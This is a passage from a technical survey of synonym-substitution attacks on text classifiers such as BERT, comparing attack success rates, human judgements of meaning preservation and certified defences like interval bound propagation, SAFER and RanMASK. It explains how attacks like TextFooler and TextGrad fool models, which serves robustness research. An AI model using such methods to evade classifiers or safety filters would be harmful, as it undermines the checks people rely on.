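| TextFooler | 14.6% | 42.7% | 62.8% | 75.4% | 82.8% | 86.7% |
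| TextGrad | 31.6% | 56.8% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 93.5% | 95.8% |

Raising the share of words that TextFooler may change from 10% to 30% doubled its success. The number of substitutes per word has a smaller effect. On AG News, the defence in *MaskPure* kept 76.3% accuracy when TextFooler could choose from 12 substitutes per word and 69.3% when it could choose from 50.

Query limits favour some search methods over others. In *TextHacker* (2022), the genetic and PSO attacks did poorly against BERT on IMDB with up to 2,000 queries per text, but their success rose rapidly beyond that. Li and colleagues left both attacks out of TextDefender and justified its query limit partly by arguing that almost no model stays accurate against an attacker who can make a very large number of queries. Their figures therefore measure resistance to attackers with a limited number of queries.

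The choice of attack can reverse the verdict on a defence. TextGrad is a white-box attack that treats the choice of positions and substitutes as a set of probabilities, adjusts them by following the gradient and then samples real words from them. The paper tests it and seven other attacks on BERT models trained with six defences, changing at most 25% of the words. The table shows attack success rates on SST-2:

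| Attack | Undefended BERT | ASCC |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 85.7% | 27.7% |
| TextFooler | 82.8% | 83.5% |
| TextGrad | 93.5% | 92.0% |

ASCC would look like a very strong defence if it were tested only with GBDA, a gradient-based attack like TextGrad. ASCC training may have given the model gradients that mislead GBDA's search. FreeLB without its limit on perturbation size, the main change in FreeLB++, cut TextFooler's success from 82.8% to 72.0%, but TextGrad still succeeded at least 89% of the time against each of the six defences. ASCC did a little better on RTE, a small dataset about whether one text implies another, where TextGrad's success fell from 71.9% to 67.5%.

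Two groups can measure different accuracies under attack even with the same stated limits. The AdvFooler paper follows TextDefender's limits on AG News, but its undefended BERT had 36.8% accuracy under TextFooler, where Li and colleagues measured 19.1%. The gains over the undefended model were much closer for FreeLB, at 13.1 points in one study and 12.5 in the other, and for RanMASK, at 17.8 and 18.8. ASCC's gain varied more, at 4.4 and 9.1 points. Comparing accuracies under attack from two papers is therefore risky, and gains over each paper's own baseline are more informative.

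### Sentences close to the test sentences

All these tests ask whether an attacker can change the label of particular texts in a test set. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, asked whether a model that resists a synonym swap in a test sentence also resists it in similar sentences. Their method has three steps:

1. For a word in the test sentence, pick a synonym from the counter-fitted list. If several pairs are possible, take the one whose two words get the most different scores from the model on their own.
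2. Change up to six words of the sentence, using a masked language model to suggest words that read naturally. The new sentence may have a different meaning from the original.
3. Check whether swapping the pair changes the label of the new sentence.

In one example, the test sentence compares a film to "a bad high school production of grease". The method changed "grease" to "musicals". A robustly trained model then labelled the sentence negative with 60% confidence, but replacing "bad" with "unhealthy" changed the label to positive with 67% confidence.

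The CNN, the LSTM and a model that ignores word order were trained with Jia and colleagues' box training, and a small transformer was trained with a related method. The table shows success rates on SST-2 before and after robust training. The last column gives the share of test sentences for which the new method found a nearby sentence that fails.

| Model | Genetic attack | BAE | Nearby sentence fails |
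|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 57.0 → 28.0% | 69.7 → 63.1% | 99.7 → 88.4% |
| CNN | 62.0 → 23.0% | 71.0 → 64.4% | 99.8 → 96.0% |
| LSTM | 60.0 → 24.0% | 68.3 → 61.0% | 99.5 → 77.5% |
| Transformer | 73.0 → 56.0% | 74.3 → 71.6% | 98.0 → 96.2% |

Robust training made the genetic attack much less successful, but for the CNN and the transformer, almost every test sentence still had a close variant that the model misclassified. Producing that variant took an average of 1.3 to 1.8 word substitutions in the robust models. The synonym pairs came from the same list used in training, so a mismatch between lists can't explain the failures.

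This test is very strict. Every classifier has sentences near the boundary between its labels, where treating two synonyms slightly differently is enough to change its answer. A search that can alter six words will often reach one, so a 96% rate doesn't mean the model fails on 96% of similar sentences. Some of the failures are also debatable. When Zhang and colleagues had people label 100 of the sentences from their search, the sentiment stayed the same after the swap in 71% of cases, compared with 85% for the original test sentences. Still, the results show that robustness on a test sentence is weak evidence of robustness on sentences one or two words away.

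### What a fair test would require

The defender should choose a synonym list without seeing the attacker's, as Li and colleagues recommend, and the attacks should take words from several sources. A second result, with the attacker and defender using the same list, would show how much of the gain depends on sharing it. Defences that combine many copies of a text should average the scores for those copies. Every defence should also be tested against a label-only attack with at least a few thousand queries per text.

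The attacker should know how the defence works and adapt to it, by rescaling the scores of an overconfident model or averaging repeated runs of one whose outputs vary randomly. The attacks should include a white-box attack such as TextGrad, and a text should count as safe only if all of them fail on it. Researchers should also report results at several limits on changed words and queries, alongside those of an undefended model trained and attacked in the same way.

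None of the tests above meets all these conditions. TextDefender kept the word lists separate and averaged scores, but all three of its attacks were greedy searches that rely on scores. Raina and colleagues rescaled the scores but ran no label-only attack in their main tests. The label-only tests of A2T and ASCC allowed only 100 queries per text.

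## Do the attacks really swap words for synonyms?

The tests described so far count every changed prediction as the classifier's error. This is fair only if the original label still fits the altered text. Ivgi and Berant found that TextFooler replaced "compelling" in a positive film review, which then read "it proves quite unconvincing as an intense, brooding character study". A classifier that switches to negative on this sentence is correct, but the test counts this as a successful attack. If many successful attacks are like this one, the models are less fragile than published results suggest, and adversarial training teaches them wrong labels.

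### From word ratings to "96% to 99%"

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, concluded that 96% to 99% of successful attacks on BERT don't preserve meaning. They attacked models fine-tuned on AG News and on short Yelp reviews, then drew 100 substitutions from each of four attacks. Five crowd workers rated whether each substitution preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They saw the original and altered fragments together, with the changed word highlighted.

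| Attack | Average rating | Substitutions rated above 5 | Estimated share of attacks that preserve meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

The last column is a calculation, since nobody rated whole texts. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every substitution in it scores at least 5, which means "somewhat agree". If a share q of substitutions pass, an attack that changes i words passes with probability qⁱ. Averaging over attacks gives

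P(valid) = Σ p(i) · qⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words. With TextFooler's q of 0.24, a one-word attack passes 24% of the time, a two-word attack 5.8% and a five-word attack 0.08%. Nearly all of the 4% therefore comes from attacks that change one or two words.

The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent, which they aren't. Suppose a two-word attack makes one mild swap with a 40% chance of passing and one drastic swap with an 8% chance. The average is still 24%, but both pass only 3.2% of the time, compared with the formula's 5.8%. Hauser and colleagues expect the formula to overestimate in this way, because most of the attacks choose their final swap to keep the sentence similar to the original. Differences between texts have the opposite effect. If each swap passes 44% of the time in half of the texts and 4% in the other half, the average is again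 24%, but 9.8% of two-word attacks pass. For five-word attacks, the share that pass would be about ten times the formula's estimate.

Ratings of whole texts are a rough check on whether the swapped words are synonyms. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, had five people compare original texts with successful TextFooler versions, 100 from each dataset. On Yelp, the raters judged about 8% of these versions similar in meaning to the originals, and counting only those lowered TextFooler's success rate from 90.5% to 7.2%. On single sentences from film reviews, they judged 43% similar, which lowered the rate from 96.4% to 41.5%.

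The 4% estimate is plausible for long reviews but probably much too low for short sentences. Part of the gap may arise because Herel and colleagues asked whether two texts had a similar meaning. Hauser and colleagues warn that people readily call long texts similar when only a few words differ.

### Where the bad substitutes come from

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined the words that attacks substitute. WordNet groups synonyms by sense, but PWWS draws substitutes from all of a word's senses. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" expresses a good opinion, and "commend" is a synonym for that sense. PWWS can also choose "urge", a synonym for a different sense, to push for something.

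Chiang and Lee used a program to pick the sense of each replaced word in 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on AG News. Of 26,600 substitutions, 20% matched the word's sense in the sentence and 75% matched a different sense of the word. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, such as a different tense. The program can pick the wrong sense and so count a good synonym as a mismatch, but human ratings of PWWS were no more favorable.

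They then examined the other sources of substitutes. For each word that TextFooler had replaced, they collected 30 candidates from counter-fitted vectors and from BERT. The table gives the average number of candidates of each kind.

| Source | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Other form of the word | Antonym | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 1.55 | 0 | 27.22 |
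| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 27.99 |

The last column makes the word lists look worse than they are. Zang and colleagues counted fewer than four WordNet substitutes per word on IMDB, so most of any 30-word list has to fall outside WordNet, however good the list is. Chiang and Lee judged the words outside WordNet mostly unrelated to the original, but they did not have people rate them.

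Attacks filter their candidate substitutions, but Chiang and Lee found the filters weak. Similarity between counter-fitted vectors separated right-sense synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but it scored only 0.63 at separating right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms. TextFooler's sentence encoder rated sentences with antonyms about as similar to the original as sentences with synonyms. In an example from Herel and colleagues, the encoder gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90, slightly higher than for "so good" and "so tasty".

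### Why a label can survive when the meaning doesn't

The attacks look much better when researchers ask people to label the texts instead of judging whether the meaning has changed. Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 attacked IMDB reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original sentiment. The same volunteers gave the pairs an average similarity rating of 2.23, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). Jin and colleagues found that human labels for the original and TextFooler versions agreed on 92% of film-review sentences and 85% of SNLI pairs.

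In a far larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) recruited 378 people to judge more than 3,000 original and altered texts. The texts were up to 50 words long and came from three sentiment datasets and nine attacks. Participants labelled some texts without seeing the originals, then compared other altered texts with their originals and rated whether the meaning was preserved, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

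| Texts | Correct label | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| Genetic attack, faster version | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 |

Guessing between two labels is right half the time, so readers could tell almost nothing about the sentiment of texts altered by BAE. They labeled TextFooler's texts only three points less accurately than the originals. Most of TextFooler's successful attacks on short reviews therefore caused real classifier errors, even though readers thought the altered texts kept only part of the original meaning.

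A word swap can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label, because the label records only one property of the text. If an attack changes "plot" to "conspiracy" in a complaint about a film, the sentence becomes odd but is still a complaint. Reviewers also tend to repeat their verdict, so one bad substitution may not change the label. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that changing more words made the meaning less clear but did not affect how often people chose the right label.

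News stories also tend to keep their topic when the substitutes are poor synonyms. In an example from *RTD-Guard* (2026), an attack on a story about email scams turned a police force's "fraud squad chief" into its "hoax battalion leiter". The classifier's label changed to world news, though the story still reads as one about technology.

Word substitutions are much more likely to change the correct label when it depends on exact meaning. In *AdvExpander* (2020), people judged whether two Quora questions meant the same thing. Their accuracy fell to 71.5% on questions altered by TextFooler, mostly because of poor synonyms such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer".

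Substitutions chosen by hand often obscure the intended sentiment too. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that people fooled a sentiment classifier in about half of their attempts, but other readers found the intended sentiment in only 58% of those successes. Some of the difficulty evidently lies in the task, since the easiest way to change a classifier's prediction about a review is to make the review less clear.

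*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) is often cited for its claim that around 90% of attack examples change the meaning or mislead human annotators, but that figure includes many examples that no person judged. Filters first discarded 60% to 80% of the examples because they failed to fool other models or changed too many words. Annotators then disagreed too much on 30% to 40% of the remaining examples and gave a different label to 20% to 30%.

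### Checks by people and language models since 2025

Recent attacks still often fail to preserve meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that replaces words with a masked language model's suggestions and can also delete them. Human judges found that 7% of the sampled examples preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. All the sampled examples came from a fact-checking dataset, where small changes matter a great deal, and nearly all were attacks on a model that had already been adversarially trained.

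In 2026, Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the output of several label-only attacks. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original film-review sentences in MR correctly, but matched the original label on only 61% to 66% of the attacked versions. On AG News, where the labels are news topics, it labelled 89.4% of the originals correctly and matched the original label on 76% to 82% of the attacked versions. The larger drop on MR fits the idea that attacks destroy sentiment more easily than topic.

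But a model used as a judge can also make mistakes, and substitutions may fool it too. *UNMASK* (2026) tested whether language models could tell if a sentence pair had the right inference label, using 1,350 pairs that many people had annotated. Gemini Flash agreed with the human labels 81.6% of the time. An automatic check with that error rate can remove many bad examples, but it can't show that an attack preserves labels 95% of the time.

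### What stricter rules do to the attacks

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether substitutions preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree", TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. They then raised TextFooler's minimum similarity thresholds until people agreed on average. The new version required a similarity of 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, and it rejected swaps that a grammar checker flagged.

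TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB, from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. Most of the drop came from the word-similarity rule; without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB texts.

Hauser and colleagues object that such high thresholds also discard many substitutions that people accept. They made a gentler correction to TextFooler's code, which compares each new version of a text with the previous version, so small changes can add up to a large one. Comparing each version with the original instead, at the same sentence threshold, cut TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

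Ivgi and Berant built their filter after seeing examples like "unconvincing". They started from the genetic attack's synonym dictionary and rejected any swap that changed the part of speech, lowered sentence similarity too far or made the text more than 25% harder for GPT-2, an early text-generating model, to predict. On BoolQ, they also disallowed swaps of nouns, verbs and adjectives that appeared in the question.

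To test these rules, 25 graduate students in language processing labelled original texts, random permitted variants and variants found by the BFF attack. No student saw two versions of the same text.

| Dataset | Original | Random variant | BFF variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| SST-2 | 97.0% | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| BoolQ | 89.0% | 91.5% | 83.5% |

The substitutions mostly preserved the labels, though the sample included only 50 IMDB texts and 100 from each of the other datasets. Even under these rules, an ordinary BERT classified only 41.2% of IMDB reviews correctly when attacked. BERT is therefore vulnerable on long texts, though much less than TextFooler's original settings suggest.

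BFF's variants were harder for people than random ones on all three datasets, most clearly on BoolQ. A search looks for texts that change the model's answer, and a good model's answer will change when a text's true label has changed. The few bad texts that the filter lets through therefore tend to make up a larger share of what the search finds.

### What wrong labels teach a model

If the altered review calls a film "unconvincing" but its training label is still positive, the model can lower its loss only by giving less weight to "unconvincing". Over thousands of such examples, it learns to ignore words that should determine the label. A2T-MLM's drop in clean accuracy was an early sign of this. Morris and colleagues saw a milder version on MR, where adding TextFooler's 7,382 examples to the training data slightly lowered BERT's accuracy, while adding 825 examples from their stricter attack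 did not. Neither set made the model more robust.

The defence that Hauser and colleagues built shows how a model can score well while learning the wrong lesson. During training, it picks the 40% of words with the largest gradients and replaces each with a random word whose counter-fitted similarity is above 0.5, favouring the less similar ones. At test time, it makes eight versions of a text by randomly replacing 40% of the words, then adds up the model's scores. Attack success rates were:

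| Defence | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | Yelp, TextFooler | Yelp, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 20.7% | 90.5% | 49.5% |
| Training step | 52.4% | 18.6% | 29.8% | 16.5% |
| Both steps | 3.9% | 3.7% | 4.4% | 4.9% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than one point on both datasets. Training took five and a half hours on AG News, compared with 160 hours for training that generated attack examples throughout.

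The figures below 5% are less impressive than they look because the test was easy. The test-time step faced only stored attack examples, and no attacker searched for examples that would fool the whole system. The defence also used the same similarity threshold as the attacker. Hauser and colleagues had added that threshold to BERT-Attack, which normally has none.

A bigger problem is that TextFooler's substitutes meet the same threshold, even though the raters mostly did not think they preserved meaning. The defence therefore trains BERT to keep its answer after substitutions like these. Hauser and colleagues concede that a text with 40% of its words replaced at random may not be a valid input.

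Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, measured the cost directly. Their second attack replaces one word with its antonym, usually changing the right answer, and succeeds when the model fails to notice. They tested BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, where "employers" becoming "employee" can break the link between two sentences. The training methods were A2T and SAFER's random synonym swaps. Success rates were:

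| Training | BERT, synonyms | BERT, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Balanced (triplet version) | 25.7% | 34.3% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER's training gave the most protection against synonyms and made both models more likely to overlook an antonym. Some antonym swaps leave the right answer unchanged, so the measured rates of overlooked antonyms are too high, but that doesn't explain why they rose with SAFER. The synonym lists may be part of the cause, since Chen and colleagues took them from GloVe vectors, in which opposites can be close neighbours. A2T, which requires each substitute and the whole altered text to be very similar to the original, barely changed the antonym rate.

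The last row shows their remedy, which adds a loss term that pulls the model's representation of a text towards a version with synonyms and pushes it away from a version with an antonym. Models trained this way detected far more antonyms than ordinarily trained models, but lost much of SAFER's protection against synonyms.

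## Can training guarantee that no substitution changes the prediction?

Accuracy under attack can overstate a model's robustness. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang and colleagues measured the gap on film-review sentences short enough to check exhaustively. With at most three synonym swaps, no sentence had more than 5,136 variants. A small CNN trained on fresh attack examples had 76.8% accuracy under the attack and 74.6% when they checked every variant. With typing errors instead of synonyms, some sentences had 1.4 million variants, and accuracy was 74.9% under the attack but 25.8% under the exhaustive check.

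Nobody can check every variant of a long review, so certified accuracy depends on proofs that cover all of them in one calculation.

### Interval bound propagation

In 2019, Huang et al. and Jia et al. each adapted interval bound propagation (IBP) from image recognition to text. IBP starts with a box around the vectors of each word and its synonyms. For every unit in every layer, it then computes an interval that contains the unit's value whichever synonyms the attacker picks.

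If a unit adds two inputs with weights 1 and −2, and each input can lie anywhere in [0, 1], the sum lies in the interval [−2, 1]. It is lowest, at −2, when the first input is 0 and the second is 1, and highest, at 1, when the first is 1 and the second is 0. In general, the upper bound is computed from the top of an input's range if its weight is positive and from the bottom if its weight is negative. The lower bound is computed the opposite way.

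Many networks follow such a sum with a function that never falls as its input rises, so IBP only has to apply the function to both ends of the interval. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns [−2, 1] into [0, 1]. The next layer takes these intervals as its inputs, and the process repeats until it gives an interval for each label's score. Suppose a review is negative, and the bounds put the "negative" score in [1.2, 3.0] and the "positive" score in [−0.5, 0.9]. No permitted substitution can change the label, because the lowest possible "negative" score is above the highest possible "positive" one. If the "positive" interval reached 1.5 instead, the result would be inconclusive, because the model might be vulnerable on that review or the bounds might just be too wide.

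Training can make the bounds narrower. Jia and colleagues minimised

(1 − κ) · (ordinary loss) + κ · (upper bound on the loss),

where κ sets the balance. They began with boxes shrunk to a point and let them grow to full size during training, while raising κ from zero. Starting with full-size boxes cost a CNN five points of certified accuracy.

The boxes allow every word in the text to change at once. Huang and colleagues used a tighter shape to limit the number of changes. Suppose a sentence has 20 replaceable words, and any single swap moves some first-layer unit by at most 0.1. Boxes allow that unit to move by up to 2.0. For a limit of three swaps, Huang and colleagues build their shape by taking every version of the sentence with one swap and tripling its distance from the original. The unit can then move by only 0.3, the most that three swaps could achieve.

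The table compares certified accuracy with accuracy under the genetic attack for Jia and colleagues' IMDB models.

| Training | CNN, genetic attack | CNN, certified | LSTM, genetic attack | LSTM, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Four random variants per text | 35.2% | 0.3% | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% | 64.7% | 63.0% |

For the CNN trained with IBP, the two figures are less than a point apart, so a stronger attack within these synonym sets could lower its accuracy only slightly. For the CNN trained on random variants, they are 35 points apart, so its true robustness could be almost anywhere between them.

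Certificates are also fast to compute. Certifying 1,000 reviews with the CNN took five seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours. When the genetic attack succeeded against the IBP-trained CNN, it usually changed only a couple of words. Before the attack, the CNN had given the correct label more than 70% confidence in only 14% of these cases, compared with 92% for the ordinary model.

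### Why the bounds loosen and what narrow bounds cost

IBP treats the inputs to each unit as if they could vary independently, although they all depend on the same words. Suppose two units compute a = x − 2y and b = x − y, with x and y in [0, 1]. Their intervals are [−2, 1] and [−1, 1]. If a unit in the next layer computes a − b, IBP gives it the interval [−3, 2]. But a − b equals −y, which always lies in [−1, 0], so after two layers the interval is already five times as wide as the true range.

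The extra width also grows from layer to layer. A unit with weights 1 and −2 produces an interval three times as wide as its inputs' intervals. If every unit in a 12-layer network did the same, a width of 0.01 at the input would grow to more than 5,000 at the output. Training against the bound prevents this by keeping the weights small where word vectors vary. This also makes the network less sensitive to differences between words, including some that help it classify ordinary text.

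Robust training lowered the clean accuracy of Jia and colleagues' CNN from 89% to 81% on IMDB, and that of their simplest model from 83% to 79% on SNLI. The robust CNN got only 86% on its own training reviews, lower than the ordinary model's accuracy on test reviews. A deeper or wider network did not help, so lack of capacity probably wasn't the cause.

The loss of accuracy was larger on harder tasks. When Yang and colleagues trained an LSTM with the method on Yelp reviews with five possible star ratings, its clean accuracy was 42.6%, down from 64.8% with ordinary training. The PWWS attack lowered it only to 42.1%, but the defended model already misclassified most unaltered reviews. Training the LSTM on IMDB also took 48 minutes per epoch, compared with one minute for ordinary training. Jia and colleagues had reported an overhead of only two to four times, so it apparently depends a great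 deal on the implementation.

### What this meant for transformers

Transformers such as BERT combine words through attention. For each word, the network scores all the words in the text, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the words' vectors. IBP has to bound each step separately. If a text has two words and each score can be anywhere in [0, 2], each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. The bounds therefore allow both weights to be 0.88 at once, for a total of 1.76 instead of 1.

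IBP can handle a small amount of attention. Jia and colleagues certified 72.4% of SNLI pairs with a small attention model, close to its 73.7% accuracy under the genetic attack. BERT, however, applies attention in 12 layers. Huang's group had tested only networks with few layers and expected the bounds to loosen in deeper ones. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) later reported no usable result from IBP with BERT because the bounds had grown too loose. Yang and colleagues left IBP out of their BERT tests for a similar reason.

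Besides depth, BERT's use of word pieces is an obstacle. A word and its synonym may take up different numbers of positions, and then a box around each position no longer describes the swap.

### Giving synonyms the same code

The Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) avoids bounds altogether. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, replaced groups of synonyms with a single code before the text reaches the classifier. Their algorithm goes through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the least frequent:

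1. If the word has no code yet but one of its synonyms does, the word takes the code of the closest such synonym.
2. If none of its synonyms has a code either, the word becomes its own code.
3. The word passes its code on to any of its synonyms that still lack one.

A word's synonyms are up to ten neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in the counter-fitted embedding space. The classifier then trains on the encoded texts as usual.

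This guarantees, for any network including BERT, that replacing a word with another that shares its code leaves the classifier's input unchanged. But each word has only one code, while groups of synonyms can overlap. "Substantial", for example, belongs to two groups. SEM puts it in one of them, so swapping it with a word from the other still changes the input.

Merging both groups would close that gap, but Jia and colleagues found that merging all linked synonyms puts "good" and "bad" in the same group. Merging would also have had no effect on 24,389 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, because those words had no neighbours to swap with.

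In Yang and colleagues' tests on IMDB, SEM raised BERT's accuracy under PWWS from 16.6% to 72.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 89.9%. Training took no longer than usual. The attack still changed the label on about one review in six, even though the attack and SEM both used counter-fitted neighbours as synonyms. FTML, which moves synonyms' vectors together without merging them, reached 81.2% under PWWS.

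Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, considered a fixed code too restrictive and swapped in random synonyms during both training and use. An LSTM's accuracy on IMDB under the PWWS attack rose from 26.3% to 82.2%, while its clean accuracy fell by less than two points. However, the method does not guarantee for any text that no substitution changes the prediction, and its random predictions may also have disrupted the attack's search.

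### Guarantees from random copies

Random substitution can support a proof if the classifier takes a vote over many randomly altered copies of the text, as SAFER and RanMASK do. Their proofs compare the altered copies of the original text with those of an attacked text, and don't depend on the network's structure. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) notes that this approach works for models that process pieces of words, which IBP can't handle.

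SAFER classifies many random copies of a text and predicts the label that gets the most votes. To make each copy, it replaces every word with one drawn at random from that word's pool of replacements. Suppose the pools of a word and its synonym have the same size and share 90% of their entries. Swapping one for the other then changes the distribution of copies by at most 10%, so each label's share of the vote changes by at most 10 percentage points. With several such swaps, the overlaps multiply. After five, the distributions still overlap by at least 0.9⁵ = 59%, so a label's share can change by at most 41 points. If the right label started with 95% of the vote, it keeps at least 54% and still wins. After six swaps, the lower bound falls to 48%, which is too low to guarantee that it wins.

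The pools overlap because of the synonym table, so SAFER's proofs cover only substitutions listed in it. If a substitute isn't listed, its pool might share no words with the original word's pool, and that single swap could change every vote.

Large overlaps can also lower accuracy on unmodified text. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, SAFER's random replacements link many unrelated words, and strengthening its robustness lowered this accuracy from 96% to 82%. The paper's method, CISS, adds randomness to the model's internal representation of the text rather than to the words. It certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews, about seven points more than the next-best method on each dataset.

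RanMASK hides random words instead of replacing them, and its proof needs no synonym table. A hidden word can't affect the prediction, whatever the attacker has put in its place. An average AG News text has 44 words, so hiding 90% of them leaves about four visible. If the attacker changes five words, the chance that a copy shows none of them is

C(39, 4) / C(44, 4) = 82,251 / 135,751 = 0.61,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. The changes can therefore affect at most 39% of the copies. If more than 89% of copies vote for the right label, it keeps its majority whatever the five new words are, even if they aren't synonyms.

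RanMASK replaces the assumption about words with a limit on how many of them change. With seven changed words, more than half of the masked copies contain at least one that is still visible, so this argument no longer proves that the prediction stays the same. TextDefender let attackers change about 13 words in a text of this length, so its results for RanMASK measure resistance to particular attacks and provide little evidence about certificates. The guarantee also depends on the amount of masking. If RanMASK hides only 5% of the words, a single changed word is visible in about 95% of copies, and the proof can't cover even one substitution, although this setting resisted TextFooler well when the copies voted.

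Both proofs rest on votes from a sample of copies, so they hold with a chosen level of confidence rather than with certainty. With the 5,000 copies that SAFER uses, a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality) implies with 99% confidence that the true share of votes is at most 2.1 percentage points below the observed share. Certifying one text this way takes 5,000 runs of the classifier, while IBP needs about two.

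### Are growth bounds certificates?

Two recent methods aim to offer certified robustness without the cost of IBP. The penalty that Bouri and Saoud add to the training loss is the sum of the entries in a Growth Bound Matrix (GBM). Each entry M is a limit on how steeply one output of a layer can change with one input, over all possible inputs. If the inputs move by amounts δ, the output can move by at most

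M₁|δ₁| + M₂|δ₂| + … .

For the unit with weights 1 and −2, the entries are 1 and 2. If its inputs move by 0.1 and 0.3, its output moves by at most 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. On IMDB, the penalty cut the sum of the entries for an LSTM from 96.5 to 45.3. An epoch took 25 seconds, compared with nearly five minutes for IBP.

The inequality is correct, and it could in principle certify a text. A program would have to follow the bound from the word vectors to the final scores, insert the distance from each word to its farthest synonym, and check that the result is smaller than the model's margin. Bouri and Saoud don't report how many texts pass this check. They describe GBM as achieving 84.3% certified robust accuracy on IMDB, about 16.7 points above IBP. But those figures come from the LSTM's accuracy under the PSO attack, which was 84.3% with GBM and 67.6% with IBP, and involve no proof.

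In any case, the LSTM's bound would be insufficient because Bouri and Saoud compute it only for the network's last step in each reading direction, and most words of a review affect the result through a long chain of earlier steps.

S-GBT, the successor to GBM from Bouri and colleagues, adds a term for the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slopes change. Its bound on how much the output can change is GBM's sum plus a second sum that is never negative. The bound therefore can't be tighter than GBM's, although the paper describes it as tighter.

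The function x² between 0 and 1 shows why. Its slope is at most 2 and its second derivative is always 2. Moving from 0 to 0.5 changes the output by 0.25, but GBM's bound is 2 × 0.5 = 1 and S-GBT's is 1 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 1.25. Replacing the maximum slope in S-GBT's bound with the actual slope at the starting point, which is zero, would give a tighter bound of exactly 0.25.

The "certified" figure of 90.7% for S-GBT, like the one for GBM, is accuracy under the PSO attack, here for a CNN on Yahoo! Answers. Like the paper's PWWS figures, it counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. The CNN's clean accuracy was 63.3%, so it classified about 57% of all texts correctly under attack.

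The comparison evidently counts the older defences differently, since their figures match those of Yang and colleagues, who attacked 1,000 random test texts. Bouri and Saoud also describe a random sample and mention no filter. The next table gives accuracy under attack, with S-GBT's figures both as published and multiplied by clean accuracy.

| Model and dataset | Attack | IBP | FTML | GBM | S-GBT, published | S-GBT, all texts |
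|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDB | PWWS | 75.9% | 81.1% | 76.3% | 80.3% | 63.8% |
| CNN, IMDB | PSO | 75.9% | 81.1% | 84.3% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| LSTM, IMDB | PWWS | 67.5% | 79.0% | 76.8% | 86.1% | 76.1% |
| LSTM, IMDB | PSO | 67.6% | 78.8% | 84.3% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| CNN, Yahoo! | PWWS | 54.9% | 65.1% | 66.2% | 88.6% | 56.1% |
| CNN, Yahoo! | PSO | 54.8% | 65.0% | 67.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| LSTM, Yahoo! | PWWS | 47.3% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 88.0% | 58.4% |
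| LSTM, Yahoo! | PSO | 47.0% | 67.8% | 68.6% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

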